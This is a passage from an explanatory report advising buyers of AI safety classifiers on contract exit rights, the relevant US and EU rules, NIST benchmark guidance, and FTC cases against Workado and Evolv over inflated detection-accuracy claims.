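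A buyer should be able to stop using the classifier at once and end the contract without penalty if it fails a repeated test and the vendor can't fix it within a set period. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a language model at any time. The clause also makes the contractor liable for the costs of shutting the system down after a termination for cause, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. For a private buyer, refunds and help with moving to another product may be worth more. Suspending a safety classifier leaves the service unprotected, so the buyer needs a replacement ready or has to suspend the service too.

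A small buyer may not get all of these terms from a large vendor. If the vendor refuses, the right to leave the contract is probably the one to insist on, because the buyer can still test the classifier under the ordinary terms and leave if the results are poor.

### Official rules and whom they bind

Several official documents touch on this kind of evidence, but none sets a miss rate or a false-positive rate for safety classifiers.

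| Document | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | US executive-branch agencies that buy AI | How agencies choose, contract for and monitor AI |
| GSA's AI clause | Contractors whose federal contracts include it | Testing rights, notice of changes, government data |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nobody, since adoption is voluntary | How to run and report automated benchmarks |
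| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-22 on April 3, 2025, together with a memorandum on how agencies use AI. The two replaced Biden-era memoranda (Bell, *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*), and the OECD's policy database lists M-25-22 as active. M-25-22 directs agencies to buy systems that are "fit for purpose and deliver consistent results" and to avoid depending on a single vendor (GovCIO Media, *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*). The memoranda bind agencies but affect contractors only through what agencies require of them (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*).

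The GSA clause puts direct duties on contractors. It took effect on October 19, 2026, as a departure from GSA's existing regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. A classifier built on a language model could qualify, but a contractor's purely internal filter generally wouldn't.

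According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the draft of AI 800-2 is intended to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. A companion report, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty for readers including buyers. It describes a method for estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions that a benchmark represents. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A similar estimate of a classifier's detection rate would be more useful to a buyer than its score on a fixed list of requests, but it would still apply only to requests like those in the benchmark.

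A July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excludes adversarial tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. Buyers of safety classifiers need the most help with these two tasks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no numerical minimum, and a provider could comply by reporting a metric that doesn't help a buyer compare products, such as F1.

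A filter for an ordinary chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. If a company builds the filter into a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, Article 15 applies to the whole system, and the system's provider must comply. Article 25 also requires the provider to have written agreements with most component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. That gives the provider a legal reason to ask a classifier vendor for test results. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so buyers should check the date for their kind of system.

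### US cases against sellers of detection products

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that advertises a product's accuracy without adequate evidence. Two of its cases concern detection products, though neither product is a safety classifier for language models. Both companies settled, and the account of their conduct comes from the FTC's allegations.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, according to the FTC's announcement of the proposed order. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that the underlying model's developers had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. A safety classifier that performs well on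 public jailbreaks could likewise perform poorly for a buyer whose users submit different kinds of text.

The FTC approved the final order 3-0, on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence.

Evolv's case shows that a buyer may not be able to get a high detection rate and few false alarms together. The company sells AI-based weapons scanners, and about half of its business comes from schools. It advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In October 2022, according to the FTC, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing at a school. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. If Evolv had reported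 both rates at the same setting, schools would have seen the problem before signing contracts, most of which lasted several years.

Evolv had also advertised a report by a sports-security center as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. A buyer might have discovered this by asking who designed the test and whether the vendor could change the report.

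The settlement bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and requires it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The commissioners agreed on the complaint but not on the cancellation right. Holyoak (2024) opposed it, while Ferguson supported it as an order about future conduct, though he considered it at "the very edge" of the agency's authority.

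The FTC has been more reluctant to act against AI products over how people might use them. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and an FTC official said the agency shouldn't condemn a service simply because someone could misuse it. That reasoning doesn't protect a vendor that makes false claims about accuracy, and the FTC described fraud as a target in the same announcement.

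Neither case helps buyers much in recovering what they have already paid. As Ferguson explains, the law behind the Evolv order allows only remedies for the future. The schools that cancel can stop paying, but the order doesn't require Evolv to refund earlier payments. A buyer who wants a refund if a classifier fails its tests should write that into the contract.
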